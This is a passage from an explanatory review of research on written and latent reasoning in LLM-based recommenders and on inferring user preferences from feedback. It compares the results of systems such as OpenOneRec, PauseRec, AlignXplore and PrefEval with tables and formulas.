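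A second version, RecOne, learned from a teacher's rationales before reinforcement learning and reduced the error on music to 0.382. When the team trained it on 20,000 rationales without reinforcement learning, the error was 0.647, worse than the 0.619 of matrix factorisation, an older method that uses only past ratings. Most of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning.

Kong and colleagues also trained a version that predicted the rating without writing anything first. It did worse than a version with one free-form thinking step, which did worse than the version with three defined steps. This comparison is better evidence for written reasoning than a comparison with a different system, because the training still rewarded accurate ratings. It doesn't show that the content of the steps matters. Testing that would require a version trained to write filler of the same length.

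*MR.Rec* (Huang, Zou et al., 2025) combines reasoning with a memory of each user's past purchases and tastes. When a user asks for a cap to wear after winter, the model first identifies material and fit as relevant. It then retrieves notes on the user's taste for real leather and well-fitting clothes, and writes a description of the ideal cap, which a search engine compares with the catalogue. During training, the model's reward depends mainly on how high the right product appears in the search results.

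Removing the user's own memory lowered Recall@10 from 0.122 to 0.113, and leaving out reinforcement learning reduced performance more. Neither test isolates the effect of the reasoning. To do that, Huang and colleagues would need to test a version that retrieves memories using only the user's request, with the same training and the same amount of retrieved text.

### Tests on real services

On Amazon beauty products, tying semantic IDs to language raised OneRec-Think's Recall@5 from 0.0460 to 0.0532. Adding rationales and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.0563. These two additions improved the ranking of results more than recall, raising NDCG@5 from 0.0342 to 0.0398, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

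Writing a chain of thought for every request would be too slow for a video app. At Kuaishou, the full model therefore reasons in advance and produces the first two codes of an item, which describe a broad interest. When the user opens the app, a faster model with more recent data picks the third code.

Liu and colleagues ran this system on 1.29% of Kuaishou's traffic for one week. Its users spent 0.159% more time in the app and forwarded 0.758% more videos than users of the existing system. Such increases are valuable at this scale, and the team saw similar improvements in repeated tests. But the two systems differed in more than their reasoning, so a better test of the written steps would give some users the same trained model with the reasoning switched off. Kuaishou's developers later reported that thinking had given OneRec-Think no significant advantage on recommendation benchmarks.

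*Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test run by the Korean telecoms company SK Telecom. Customers who saw one recommendation with the model's rationale clicked 1.48 times as often as customers who saw suggestions chosen by people, and 1.61 times as often as those who saw suggestions from a conventional system. Neither of the other groups saw an explanation, so the rationale may have made the product more appealing without improving the choice of product. Showing the same products with and without the rationale would separate these effects.

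### Training on plays and skips

At Netflix, Ziabari and colleagues compared prompting and training as ways to get a model to judge whether a particular viewer would play something from a recommended row. They counted a row as skipped if the viewer scrolled past it and played a title further down. Their model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Prompting improved the model's predictions only slightly at best. With a simple question, the model predicted "play" three times as often as "skip", although the data contained equal numbers of each. Asking for a brief analysis before the prediction raised its score by 4.2%. More elaborate prompts mostly lowered the score, and one that asked for an analysis of the viewer's habits lowered it by 28.8%.

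The best training method fine-tuned the model on correct answers, then used direct preference optimization to make the correct answer in a pair more likely relative to the incorrect one. The team trained one version on answers alone and another on answers with rationales, where the incorrect answer came with an argument for the outcome that had not occurred. They tested each version with and without written reasoning. The table shows the improvement in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for plays and skips, over the untrained model's direct answers.

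| Training | Direct answer | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.2% |
| Plays and skips | 30.6% | 19.4% |
| Plays and skips with rationales | 25.7% | 32.2% |

The model achieved almost all the improvement without rationales. The best version used them and matched the accuracy of Netflix's own evaluation model, which relies on many hand-designed features. But it was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the version trained and tested without rationales, and that difference may be due to chance.

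The four trained combinations also show why a model that reasons should be compared with one trained to answer directly. Switching off the reasoning in the model trained on rationales reduced its improvement from 32.2% to 25.7%, but this narrower test can make reasoning look more important than it is. Park and colleagues found that their recommender did best when it both learned from rationales and wrote them before recommending. They compared it with one that only learned from rationales and one that only wrote them. They did not include a matching version that did neither, the kind of model that was the closest competitor at Netflix.

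Training on rationales might also improve a model that never writes them out for users. In *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), the Kuaishou team replaced some ordinary recommendation data with data that included rationales, keeping the number of training tokens equal. Direct answers improved in several of the platform's domains, whereas at Netflix training on rationales made them worse. The team does not claim to know whether the model learned to reason internally or just received more informative training text.

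## Why reasoning can make predictions of user choices worse

Some recommenders predict a user's next choice less accurately when they reason first. The clearest example is OpenOneRec, an openly released successor to Kuaishou's OneRec-Think. It represents each item as a semantic ID of three codes, and it can either predict the codes directly or write a chain of thought first. *Why Thinking Hurts* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes on Kuaishou data about advertisements, product purchases and short videos. Recall@5 is the share of a test user's several hidden items that appeared in the model's top five predictions, averaged across users.

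| Data | Parameters | Direct | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 1.7 billion | 1.78% | 1.14% | −36% |
| Advertisements | 8 billion | 2.33% | 1.23% | −47% |
| Products | 1.7 billion | 1.95% | 1.45% | −26% |
| Products | 8 billion | 2.43% | 1.71% | −30% |
| Video | 1.7 billion | 1.18% | 1.16% | −2% |
| Video | 8 billion | 1.50% | 1.50% | −0.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report a drop of up to 25% with reasoning, but their own results for advertisements show a much larger one. Reasoning also hurt the larger model more than the smaller one on both advertisements and products. Increasing model size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised Recall@5 on advertisements by 31% with direct answers, but by only 8% with reasoning. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that reasoning about users starts to help once a model is large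 enough.

Reasoning may look harmless in the video results only because the model often failed to start reasoning on that data, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. *Beyond Post-hoc Rationales* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) retested the 8-billion-parameter model and found that reasoning lowered its video score by 22%. The retest used a more lenient measure, which counts a success if any of 32 predictions is correct.

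### Attention to the text and to the history

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call linguistic inertia. They argue that when a chain of thought comes between the history and the prediction, the model relies more on the text and less on the item codes in the history.

Their first piece of evidence is the attention ratio. When the model is about to write the first code of its prediction, it gives each earlier token *j* an attention weight *a_j*. The ratio is the share of this attention that goes to item codes:

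$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{item codes}} a_j}{\sum_{j} a_j}$$

In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reasoning lowered the ratio by 9.6% on products and by 15.5% on advertisements.

Some decrease is unavoidable because the attention weights add up to 1, so up to 256 extra tokens of text will take some attention away from everything else. Attention weights also don't measure how much each token contributed to the answer. The model wrote the text after processing the history, so information about past items can reach the prediction through the text. The team also measured only the model's last layer. To show that the shift causes the losses, researchers would have to change the attention and check whether recall recovers. Baherwani and colleagues did this kind of experiment by copying attention patterns between checkpoints of small models.

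The second piece of evidence compares the scores that the model gives to all 8,192 possible first codes. Zhang and colleagues calculate these scores from the history alone, from the text alone and from both together. They then correlate two differences:

$$\delta = \ell_{\text{history+text}} - \ell_{\text{history}} \qquad b = \ell_{\text{text}} - \ell_{\text{history}} \qquad r = \operatorname{corr}(\delta, b)$$

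A high drift correlation (*r*) means that adding the text moves the scores towards those the model would give without any history. The average *r* for 300 users in the product data was 0.68.

This correlation is less striking than it looks because both differences subtract the same history-only scores. If the three sets of scores were unrelated and equally spread out, *r* would still be 0.5.

The team also replaced parts of the input with a meaningless token. As they erased up to 90% of the item codes in the history, *r* rose from 0.68 to 0.96, which was close to inevitable because little besides the text was left. When they erased 90% of the text instead, the attention ratio rose by only 1.5%, and *r* rose to 0.87. The shift in attention therefore depends little on what the text means. Erasing the text should have lowered *r* if it measured how closely the model follows that meaning.

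Length had a clearer effect. When the team cut the chain of thought to 32 tokens, the attention ratio on products returned to 0.243, its level without reasoning. Cutting a chain also removes content, so the change may not come from length alone. These tests measured attention and scores, not whether the recommendations improved.

Reasoning gave the correct code a worse rank more often at each of the three levels, from the least specific code to the most specific. On advertisements, this happened in 59.4% of cases for the first code, 64.4% for the second and 68.8% for the third. The results for products were almost the same. The damage was therefore greatest where the model had to choose between similar items.

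### Shortening the chain and correcting the scores

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. The model writes its chain of thought as usual, and a second language model condenses it into one sentence that begins "The current user's preference is". The recommender then scores the candidate items using the full history and this sentence.

The next step estimates how the model would rank the items if it relied too much on text. The method erases part of the history, has the recommender write a new chain from what is left, and scores the same candidates again. After putting both sets of scores on a common scale, it subtracts a fraction *α* of the second from the first:

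$$S(y) = z_{\text{full}}(y) - \alpha\, z_{\text{weak}}(y)$$

Suppose that *Alien* scores 1.0 and *First Man* 0.9 with Maya's full history, and that they score 1.2 and 0.2 with the weakened history, because the text mentions little besides space. With *α* = 0.2, *Alien* scores 1.0 − 0.24 = 0.76 and *First Man* scores 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.86, so *First Man*, which has more support from her actual history, moves ahead.

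The table shows Recall@5 for versions of the method with the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Advertisements | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.78% | 1.95% |
| Full chain | 1.14% | 1.45% |
| Full chain, with subtraction | 1.72% | 2.03% |
| One sentence | 1.83% | 2.05% |
| One sentence, with subtraction | 1.91% | 2.13% |
| Weakened history only | 1.46% | 1.86% |

Condensing the chains to one sentence turned a large loss relative to direct answers into a small gain, which shows that the chains contained something useful. However, the model that condensed the chains had 7 billion parameters, four times as many as the recommender, and may have improved the text as well as shortened it.

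If too little information from the history were the problem, the weakened history with a full chain written from it should have done worse than the complete history with a full chain, but it did better. The methods may have started from different lists of candidates, in which case part of the improvement comes from the list.

The remedy is also slow. On products, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the smaller model takes 3.1 seconds to answer directly, 26.1 seconds with reasoning and 31.0 seconds with the remedy. The last figure seems to leave out the time to write the second chain, unless both chains run in parallel. With the remedy, Recall@5 was 2% to 9% higher than with direct answers across the three datasets and two model sizes.

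### Rationales that give away the answer

OpenOneRec's problems could come from the rationales in its training. *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (He, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a study from Snap and the University of Virginia, tested seven kinds of rationale on Amazon beauty products. The team first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the next item, then trained copies of it to write a rationale before predicting, without reinforcement learning.

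None of the seven beat the model that predicted the next item directly, which had a Hit@5 of 0.0533. The best practically tied with it at 0.0526, about 16 fewer hits among 22,363 users. For each user, it used whichever of several rationales made the correct item most probable. The stronger teacher didn't produce more useful rationales. Free-form explanations by Gemini 3.1 Pro led to the worst score, 0.0422, while those by the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite led to 0.0520.

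All seven kinds of rationale were written with knowledge of the user's next purchase. The simplest kind only named the category of that purchase, and the prompts for Gemini included the item's title and category. In one of the resulting rationales, hair clips were the logical next purchase for someone who had bought hair treatments and a mirror, but the same history would have supported a hairbrush just as well.

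To test what such rationales contribute, He and colleagues gave the trained model the rationales written for the test users. No real system could have these, because they depend on the answer.

| Rationale given to the model | Hit@5 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.1165 |
| Five random words added | 0.1145 |
| Five random words removed | 0.0950 |
| Category of the next purchase removed | 0.0540 |

The complete rationales more than doubled the score of direct prediction. Almost all of that gain came from the category, which was a leaked label, and disappeared without it. He and colleagues present this mainly as evidence that the model is fragile. It also shows how much a correct intermediate step would help. A model that could work out the right category from the history would find many more of the right products, but training on these rationales didn't teach it to do so.

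### Words and item codes

He and colleagues also examined why written text might be a poor way to reach an item code. They first checked what the model had learned about the codes from product descriptions. Given the code of a beauty product, the model named the top-level category in 98% of cases, the full category in 7% and the title in none. Such vague knowledge gives it little basis for explaining why someone will buy a particular product next.

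Rationale training also damaged the model's ability to put its knowledge into words. Before the training, it answered 57.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, the general exam. Afterward, only 0.1% of its written answers were correct, although it still gave the correct option the highest probability on 55.2% of questions. It mostly wrote sentences such as "The user is likely to answer C" followed by a string of item codes. The low score is partly a formatting failure, but it shows that fluent sentences from such a model may convey very little of what it knows.

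The last explanation concerns the vectors that represent tokens. In plots, the vectors for words and those for item codes formed separate groups, and they stayed apart through every stage of training. He and colleagues proved a limit on how far a rationale can change the ranking in such a model. If the correct code trails another code, the rationale can change the gap between them by at most

$$B\,(\rho\,\lVert\Delta\rVert + \varepsilon)$$

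Here *B* is the greatest distance between two code vectors, and ‖Δ‖ is how far the text moves the model's internal state in the directions typical of text. The overlap *ρ*, from 0 to 1, measures how closely those directions match the ones that separate item codes, and *ε* covers any other movement. With *B* = 2, ‖Δ‖ = 5 and *ε* = 0.2, the limit is 1.4 when the overlap is 0.1 and 8.4 when it is 0.8.

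The theorem is sound, but the plots don't establish that the overlap is small, because they show token vectors rather than the internal states that *ρ* describes. The category test suggests that the overlap isn't small, since naming the right category more than doubled the hits, which would be impossible if words barely affected the scores of item codes. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with linguistic inertia, in which text has too much influence. Both explanations could be partly right if the text draws attention away from the history but usually adds too little useful information to make up for it.

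### Training that makes reasoning pay

If hindsight is the problem, rationales written without it should work better. Ye and colleagues tested this on OpenOneRec's 8-billion-parameter pretrained model, without reinforcement learning. They changed three things:

1. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote each rationale from the user's history alone.
2. A briefly trained copy of the recommender scored the rationales by how probable they made the correct item's codes, and the team kept the better half.
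3. The training loss gave extra weight to the codes.

The new loss averages the error over the whole output and adds the average error over the codes alone. For a rationale of 100 tokens followed by three codes, this raises the codes' share of the loss from about 3% to 51%.

The table shows Pass@32, the share of tests in which at least one correct item was among 32 predictions.

| Training | Mode | Advertisements | Products | Video |
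|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOneRec, fine-tuning only | Direct | 0.237 | 0.190 | 0.204 |
| | Reasoning | 0.162 | 0.115 | 0.157 |
| OpenOneRec, released version | Direct | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| | Reasoning | 0.204 | 0.147 | 0.164 |
| Ye and colleagues | Direct | 0.258 | 0.188 | 0.238 |
| | Reasoning | 0.273 | 0.198 | 0.263 |

Reinforcement learning had narrowed the gap between reasoning and direct answers in the released version but hadn't closed it. With the new training, reasoning beat direct answers by 5% to 10% on all three datasets. This is good evidence that the losses in OpenOneRec came largely from how its developers trained it to reason.

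In smaller experiments on advertisements, Pass@32 fell from 0.212 to 0.123 when the teacher was given the answer, and to 0.155 without the extra weight on the codes. On video, the extra weight mattered more than withholding the answer from the teacher.

Ye and colleagues also investigated why hindsight fails. Each correct code had a typical probability of about 3.0% when the teacher wrote its rationales knowing the answer, compared with 1.4% when it wrote them without the answer. But when the trained models had to write their own rationales for new users, the typical probability was about 0.8% for the model trained on hindsight rationales and 1.0% for the other.

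Well-written rationales were not much more useful either. The team rated rationales with a language-model judge, by their similarity to the next item's description, and by how probable they made that description. These ratings had an average correlation of only 0.07 with how much a rationale helped to predict the item's codes, so keeping the most convincing rationales may be little better than choosing at random.

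Ye and colleagues only switched off the reasoning in a model trained on both kinds of data. Their comparison lacks a model like the one in the Netflix experiment, which received the same amount of training without any rationales.

Reinforcement learning can also sometimes restore the gains. According to the *OneReason Technical Report*, Kuaishou's next model still did worse with reasoning when reinforcement learning mixed several domains, such as video and shopping, but reasoning consistently improved predictions when the training covered one domain at a time. The developers therefore trained a specialist for each domain and then combined what the specialists had learned in one model. The teacher for this model was given the next item but instructed to write as if it hadn't been, so a model can still benefit from reasoning written with hindsight if enough reinforcement learning follows. Ye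 and colleagues note that this approach requires a lot of computation.

Accuracy can recover substantially with reinforcement learning. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues on Amazon video games, the model had a Recall@5 of only 0.0256 after learning from rationales, about half of SASRec's 0.0501. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a high rank for the correct item raised its score to 0.0847. The choice of starting rationales still affected the result, as the final score was only 0.0694 when the team trained on one of five rationales picked at random for each user instead of the most helpful one.

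The chains also became shorter during reinforcement learning, although the reward didn't depend on length. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that one sentence works better than a long chain. Zhu and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can repair reasoning, but they did not report how a model with the same reinforcement learning would do if it answered directly, so it is unclear whether the repaired reasoning helps.

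On some data, reinforcement learning may not stop written reasoning from making predictions worse. *CogRec* (2026) reports that OneRec-Think, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, did worse with written reasoning than without it on Amazon sports products. Intermediate steps that use item codes instead of sentences raised Hit@10 for the paper's own model from 0.0427 to 0.0473. These steps were longer than the written reasoning, so length alone cannot explain why written reasoning hurts predictions.

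### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning avoids the problem of translating between text and item codes. The model does its intermediate computation in its internal states and writes no words until it produces the item. He and colleagues built a simple version called PauseRec, which works much like the rows of dots that helped small transformers search for matching numbers. It has four stages:

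1. The model learns what the item codes mean from product titles and categories.
2. The researchers add a new "pause" token, whose vector starts at the average of all the others. They scatter it through the product descriptions and train only this vector, so that it comes to lie between the words and the item codes.
3. The model learns to predict the next item from users' histories.
4. The researchers put five pause tokens between the history and the next item and train the model again.

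The last stage uses the ordinary next-item prediction loss, with the pauses added to the input, so the model doesn't have to imitate any rationale. It can use the five extra positions for whatever computation makes the right codes more probable. The table compares Hit@5 on three Amazon product categories.

| Method | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-item training | 0.0533 | 0.0287 | 0.0565 |
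| OneRec-Think | 0.0563 | 0.0288 | 0.0579 |
| PauseRec, one pause | 0.0562 | 0.0290 | 0.0614 |
| PauseRec, five pauses | 0.0568 | 0.0294 | 0.0615 |

PauseRec's largest gain over next-item training was 8.9%, on toys. It matched or beat OneRec-Think on most measures, but did worse on Hit@10 for beauty products. It took 107 hours of GPU time to train, compared with 306 for OneRec-Think, and 0.06 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.20.

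The pauses probably don't explain the improvement. One pause did almost as well as five, and removing the pause token's special training lowered the score on beauty products only from 0.0568 to 0.0560. The inputs also differed in He and colleagues' sample prompts, where PauseRec receives the title and category of every past purchase and the model with next-item training receives only the codes. The titles alone might explain the improvement. Testing the same prompt without pauses would show whether they do.

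Other systems give the hidden steps more structure. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Reasoning for LLM-based Recommendation*, describe HiLaR, which calculates four internal states before it names an item. During training, the first state has to match a summary of the user's whole history, the next two match more recent parts of it, and the last one matches the next item. Reinforcement learning then rewards each state for its own contribution. If ℓ_k is the average log-probability of a token in the correct title after *k* states, the contribution of state *k* is

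$$\Delta_k = \ell_k - \ell_{k-1}$$

Suppose this log-probability is −6.0 before any states, −5.2 after the first and −5.3 after the second. The first state scores 0.8 and the second scores −0.1, even if the final prediction is correct.

On Amazon toys, HiLaR had a Hit@10 of 0.121, compared with 0.116 for the best earlier latent method and 0.103 for the best system without reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting scored only 0.050, but the prompted model had no training on recommendation data, so this comparison doesn't show that latent reasoning beats written reasoning in a model trained on such data.

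*Intuition-Guided Latent Reasoning for LLM-Based Recommendation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes IntuRec, a system that starts its hidden computation from a first guess. It lists its most likely items, combines them into one vector and reasons from there. On Amazon CDs, it reached a Recall@5 of 0.0986, compared with 0.0762 when the researchers put the same items into the prompt as text. This agrees with the other evidence that text can be a poor way to give a recommender information.

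IntuRec's first guess mattered less than its name suggests. The system still scored 0.0953 when random items replaced the likely ones, but only 0.0822 without the second stage of training. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came from the additional training and network layers. More reasoning didn't help either, since IntuRec did best with a single hidden step.

*Think Globally, Generate Personally* (2026) reports more favourable results for latent (hidden) reasoning. In its tests on musical instruments and beauty products, removing this reasoning lowered performance more than removing any other part of the system.

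These systems don't produce a readable preference, so the user loses the chance to correct a mistake in it. If PauseRec's internal states wrongly represented Maya as a fan of animated musicals, neither she nor the developers would have a sentence to delete. He and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and call for better tools to examine the pauses. In one example, they found that the later pauses gave more attention to a hair supplement before the model recommended a hair spray. This clue is useful but has the same limits as the attention ratio.

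How much is lost by replacing readable reasoning with hidden steps depends on whether the text helped the recommender choose items. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) notes that being readable does not by itself make a chain of thought useful, and tests whether the interests stated in the chain can be used to find the right item. If they can't, replacing the text loses little except an explanation that was never reliable. A company could also have a separate model write a description for users to read, but editing it would not change the recommendations unless the recommender took the description as input.

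## Inferring preferences from conversation and feedback

A chatbot can learn about its users from what they write, which of two answers they pick, and how they edit its drafts. The aim is usually to infer a rule for how to treat a person, such as "keep explanations short", rather than to predict the next item they will choose. The rule has to work on subjects the person has never raised. Researchers usually test whether the rule predicts which of two new answers the person would prefer, or whether a model that follows it writes answers that suit that person.

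Finding such a rule takes induction, drawing a general conclusion from particular cases. Often there are only a few cases, and several rules fit them. Suppose Maya, the film viewer from the earlier examples, asks a chatbot why her bread didn't rise. It shows her two answers, and she picks two sentences in everyday words over a technical page about gluten and fermentation. She may prefer short answers or plain language. More choices between short, plain answers and long, technical ones won't show which, because she would make the same pick under either preference. The chatbot could find out by asking whether she would rather have a long explanation in plain words or a short one full of technical terms.

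Written reasoning steps could help a model list competing interpretations of a user's preferences and check each one against every choice the user made, though they can't prove an interpretation correct as they can prove the answer to a sum.

### Training on pairs of answers

AlignXplore, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025, is trained to infer a user's preferences from four posts, each with two responses and a record of which one the user preferred. It writes a long chain of thought and then a description of the user, which any other language model can use in its prompt. The data come from AlignX, a dataset covering 90 kinds of preference, such as how formal a response should be.

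Training has two stages. First, a stronger model writes several chains and descriptions for each user, with hints about which kinds of preference the choices might reveal. The developers keep only those that lead to a correct prediction, and fine-tune the smaller model on 3,980 examples. The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 7,000 more. A separate model, the judge, reads the description *d*, a new post *x* and two responses to it. If the user preferred response *y*₁ to response *y*₂, the reward is

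$$R = \mathbf{1}\big[P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \mid x, d) > P_{\text{judge}}(y_2 \mid x, d)\big]$$

where each probability is the judge's estimate that the user prefers that response. A description therefore earns 1 if it leads the judge to the right response and 0 if it doesn't. Output in the wrong format also earns 0.

The table shows how often the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, picked the right response in 3,000 test cases. Guessing would give 50%.

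| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 51.4% |
| The four choices themselves | 50.3% |
| Description by AlignXplore before this training | 57.6% |
| Description by AlignXplore | 65.3% |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 70.5% |
| The dataset's own description of the user | 64.6% |

The four choices did not help the judge until another model had turned them into a description. The same happened when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge. It scored 50.1% with the choices themselves and 74.0% with a description it had written. The gap is so large that the way the test presented the choices may partly explain it.

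Both training stages helped, as accuracy fell to 61.8% without reinforcement learning and to 62.8% without the first stage. The developers did not train a matching version that wrote the description without reasoning first, so these figures don't show what the chain of thought added. Qwen3-32B allows a better comparison because its reasoning can be switched on and off. The judge was 65.0% accurate when the model wrote its descriptions with reasoning and 57.6% accurate when it wrote them without. Reasoning also helped on all three parts of a second benchmark, which covered style, level of expertise and amount of information.

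Written reasoning has seldom helped next-item prediction as clearly as it has helped models infer preferences from conversation and feedback. One likely reason is that the evidence and the inferred preferences are both ordinary text, so the model doesn't have to translate its conclusions into item codes.

The developers also tested whether the skill transfers. When the evidence was users' own posts instead of their choices, AlignXplore's accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 58.3% before training. In another test, they reversed every preference in both the evidence and the test cases, so a model that had only learned what most people like would do worse. AlignXplore's accuracy fell by just 3.2 points, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size dropped 9.1 points to below chance.

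AlignXplore's descriptions scored higher than the dataset's own, but only with the small judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, AlignXplore's descriptions scored 67.6% and the dataset's scored 79.0%. AlignXplore may have learned partly how to phrase descriptions for a small model, or the larger judge may make better use of an accurate description.

The descriptions helped models less with writing responses than with judging them. The developers measured whether a description raised a model's probability of writing the preferred response more than its probability of writing the other one. AlignXplore's descriptions did so in 49.3% of cases, no better than chance, and the dataset's own descriptions did so in only 53.0%. Results were better when GPT-4, given the user's true preferences, compared finished responses. It favoured those written with AlignXplore's descriptions over those written with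 the untrained version's descriptions in 57% of cases.

*POPI* (2025), which also trains a model to summarise users' preferences, reports a narrower benefit on AlignX. Its summaries brought significant gains when the user's records carried the most information about preferences. When the evidence was pairs of answers or users' posts, accuracy stayed at 50% to 51%. This is a reason not to assume that a few choices always contain enough information to infer a user's preferences, though it doesn't refute AlignXplore's result, because the two projects trained their models differently.

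*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) describes AlignXplore's successor, which also covers news, films and shopping. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AlignX from 65.0% to 75.0%, but only from 85.9% to 86.4% on Amazon data and from 74.9% to 75.8% on MovieLens. Training a model to infer preferences in words again seems to help more with conversation than with choices of products and films.

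### Checking a guess against more behaviour

An earlier system, *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), tests its guesses about a person's preferences more extensively. It uses GPT-4o to infer how a person likes to write from examples of their emails and summaries. The model first does the same writing task while following its current guess. If the result differs from the person's own text, the model revises the guess to explain the difference, up to three times per example.

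PREDICT then splits each guess into parts. For example, the guess that someone uses conditional phrasing and emojis becomes two separate preferences. The model compares each part with the person's other texts and scores it from −2 (strongly contradicted) to +2 (strongly confirmed). After at least two checks, PREDICT drops any part with an average score below 0.25.

Suppose the emojis score 2, 1 and 2 and the conditional phrasing scores 1, −1 and −1. The averages are about 1.7 and −0.3, so the system keeps the emojis and drops the phrasing. If it had tested the guess as a whole, it might have dropped both.

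On the writing tasks, PREDICT beat the best earlier method by 41.0%. In a simple game in which users collect objects of certain colours and shapes, its margin over a method that imitates their moves was 66.2%. GPT-4o also simulated the users in the writing tasks, with fixed preferences for each type of text. A real person may use emojis with friends but never with a landlord. If the checks mix the two kinds of message, averaging could remove a real preference that holds only in some settings.

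These checks can't separate Maya's two possible preferences if every answer she has picked was both short and plain.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

A chatbot can have the right information about a user and still fail to use it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test that pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a request for which a generic answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and, after some unrelated conversation, asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans.

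When ten turns of conversation separated the user's explicitly stated preference from the request, most models followed the preference in fewer than 10% of their answers. The researchers then added one sentence to the request, reminding the model to consider the earlier discussion and the user's preferences. The table shows how often three of the stronger models followed preferences about restaurants.

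| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, the reminder helped so much that the models must usually have been able to find and apply the preference, but they rarely did so unless the user asked them to. At 300 turns, two of the three models failed even with the reminder, probably because they could no longer find the preference.

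The team also tried chain-of-thought prompting with five worked examples. In one, the user has a phobia of insects, so the assistant rules out camping and picnics and suggests beaches and pools. The examples helped, but the one-sentence reminder generally helped more. In a multiple-choice version with about 3,000 tokens of conversation between the preference and the question, one Claude 3 model scored 74% without help, 90% with the worked examples and 96% with the reminder.

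The examples may have interfered because they contain other people's preferences, which the prompt has to tell the model to ignore. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that their prompting methods made models invent preferences more often. The result applies to one style of prompt, not to reasoning in general. Without those prompting methods, the reasoning model o1-preview did best, though it also used more computation than the other models.

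Those models date from 2024. In *Know It, Act on It*, a study from July 2026, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems, some of them newer, and measured knowledge and action separately for the same preference. A "know" question asks about the preference directly, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" An "act" question asks for something the preference should affect, such as a place and packing list for a spring picnic. The share of known preferences that the system also uses is

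$$\text{utilization rate} = \frac{N_{\text{know and act}}}{N_{\text{know and act}} + N_{\text{know but not act}}}$$

The simulated users stated each preference outright, revealed it in passing (for example, by mentioning sneezing in an email they wanted polished), or discussed closely related things without naming it (for example, watery eyes on windy days and tablets that don't cause drowsiness). The table covers two models that had the conversation history in their prompts.

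| Model | How the user revealed the preference | Know | Act | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stated | 99.0% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| | In passing | 37.2% | 22.7% | 28.5% |
| | Implied | 60.7% | 27.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Stated | 99.5% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| | In passing | 56.1% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
| | Implied | 80.9% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

When users stated a preference, both models almost always recalled it, but GPT-4o acted on it only 38% of the time. Preferences mentioned in passing were harder to recall than implied ones, probably because implied preferences were closer to the subject of the conversation. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, used about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. Overall, the systems were least likely to use health and medical preferences, where a mistake can do the most harm.

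Both tests are somewhat generous. A "know" question points the model to the right subject, so the model may pass by making an inference it would not have made unasked. A system passes an "act" test if a judge finds that its answer reflects the preference better than the same model's answer without memory, which can happen by luck. GPT-4o-mini passed 14.4% of the "act" tests for preferences mentioned in passing but only 9.1% of the "know" tests, so some of its "act" passes must have come without knowledge of the preference.

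The team then examined 722 failures by a system that had information about the preference but didn't apply it. The system combined GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, a program that stores short facts from past conversations. Putting the original conversation passage into the prompt fixed 30.7% of the failures, which means Mem0 hadn't retrieved the right information. Stating the preference in plain words fixed another 53.0%. Neither change fixed the remaining 16.2%.

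In the largest group, the model had the passage but didn't work out what it implied for the new request. A written intermediate step could plausibly fill this gap, since a sentence such as "this user has a pollen allergy" was enough. However, Feng and colleagues supplied that sentence themselves and did not test whether the model would write it if asked to reason first.

### Asking instead of guessing

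When the evidence fits several preferences, a chatbot can ask the user a question. A good question splits the remaining possibilities as evenly as possible. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) turned this idea into a calculation for a simulated shop, where a customer wants one product from a list and answers only yes or no.

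At the start, each product *x* is equally likely. For each possible question *q*, a language model works out whether someone who wanted product *x* would give the answer *a*, and this probability is set to 1 or 0. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each product:

$$P(x \mid q, a) = \frac{P(a \mid x, q)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(a \mid x', q)\,P(x')}$$

One of their examples has six phone cases: two green, two red, one blue and one purple. All but one of the green cases are plastic. Each case starts with a probability of 1/6. If the customer says yes to "Is it green?", the probability of each green case rises to 1/2 and the others fall to zero. If the customer says no, the probability of each of the other four cases rises to 1/4.

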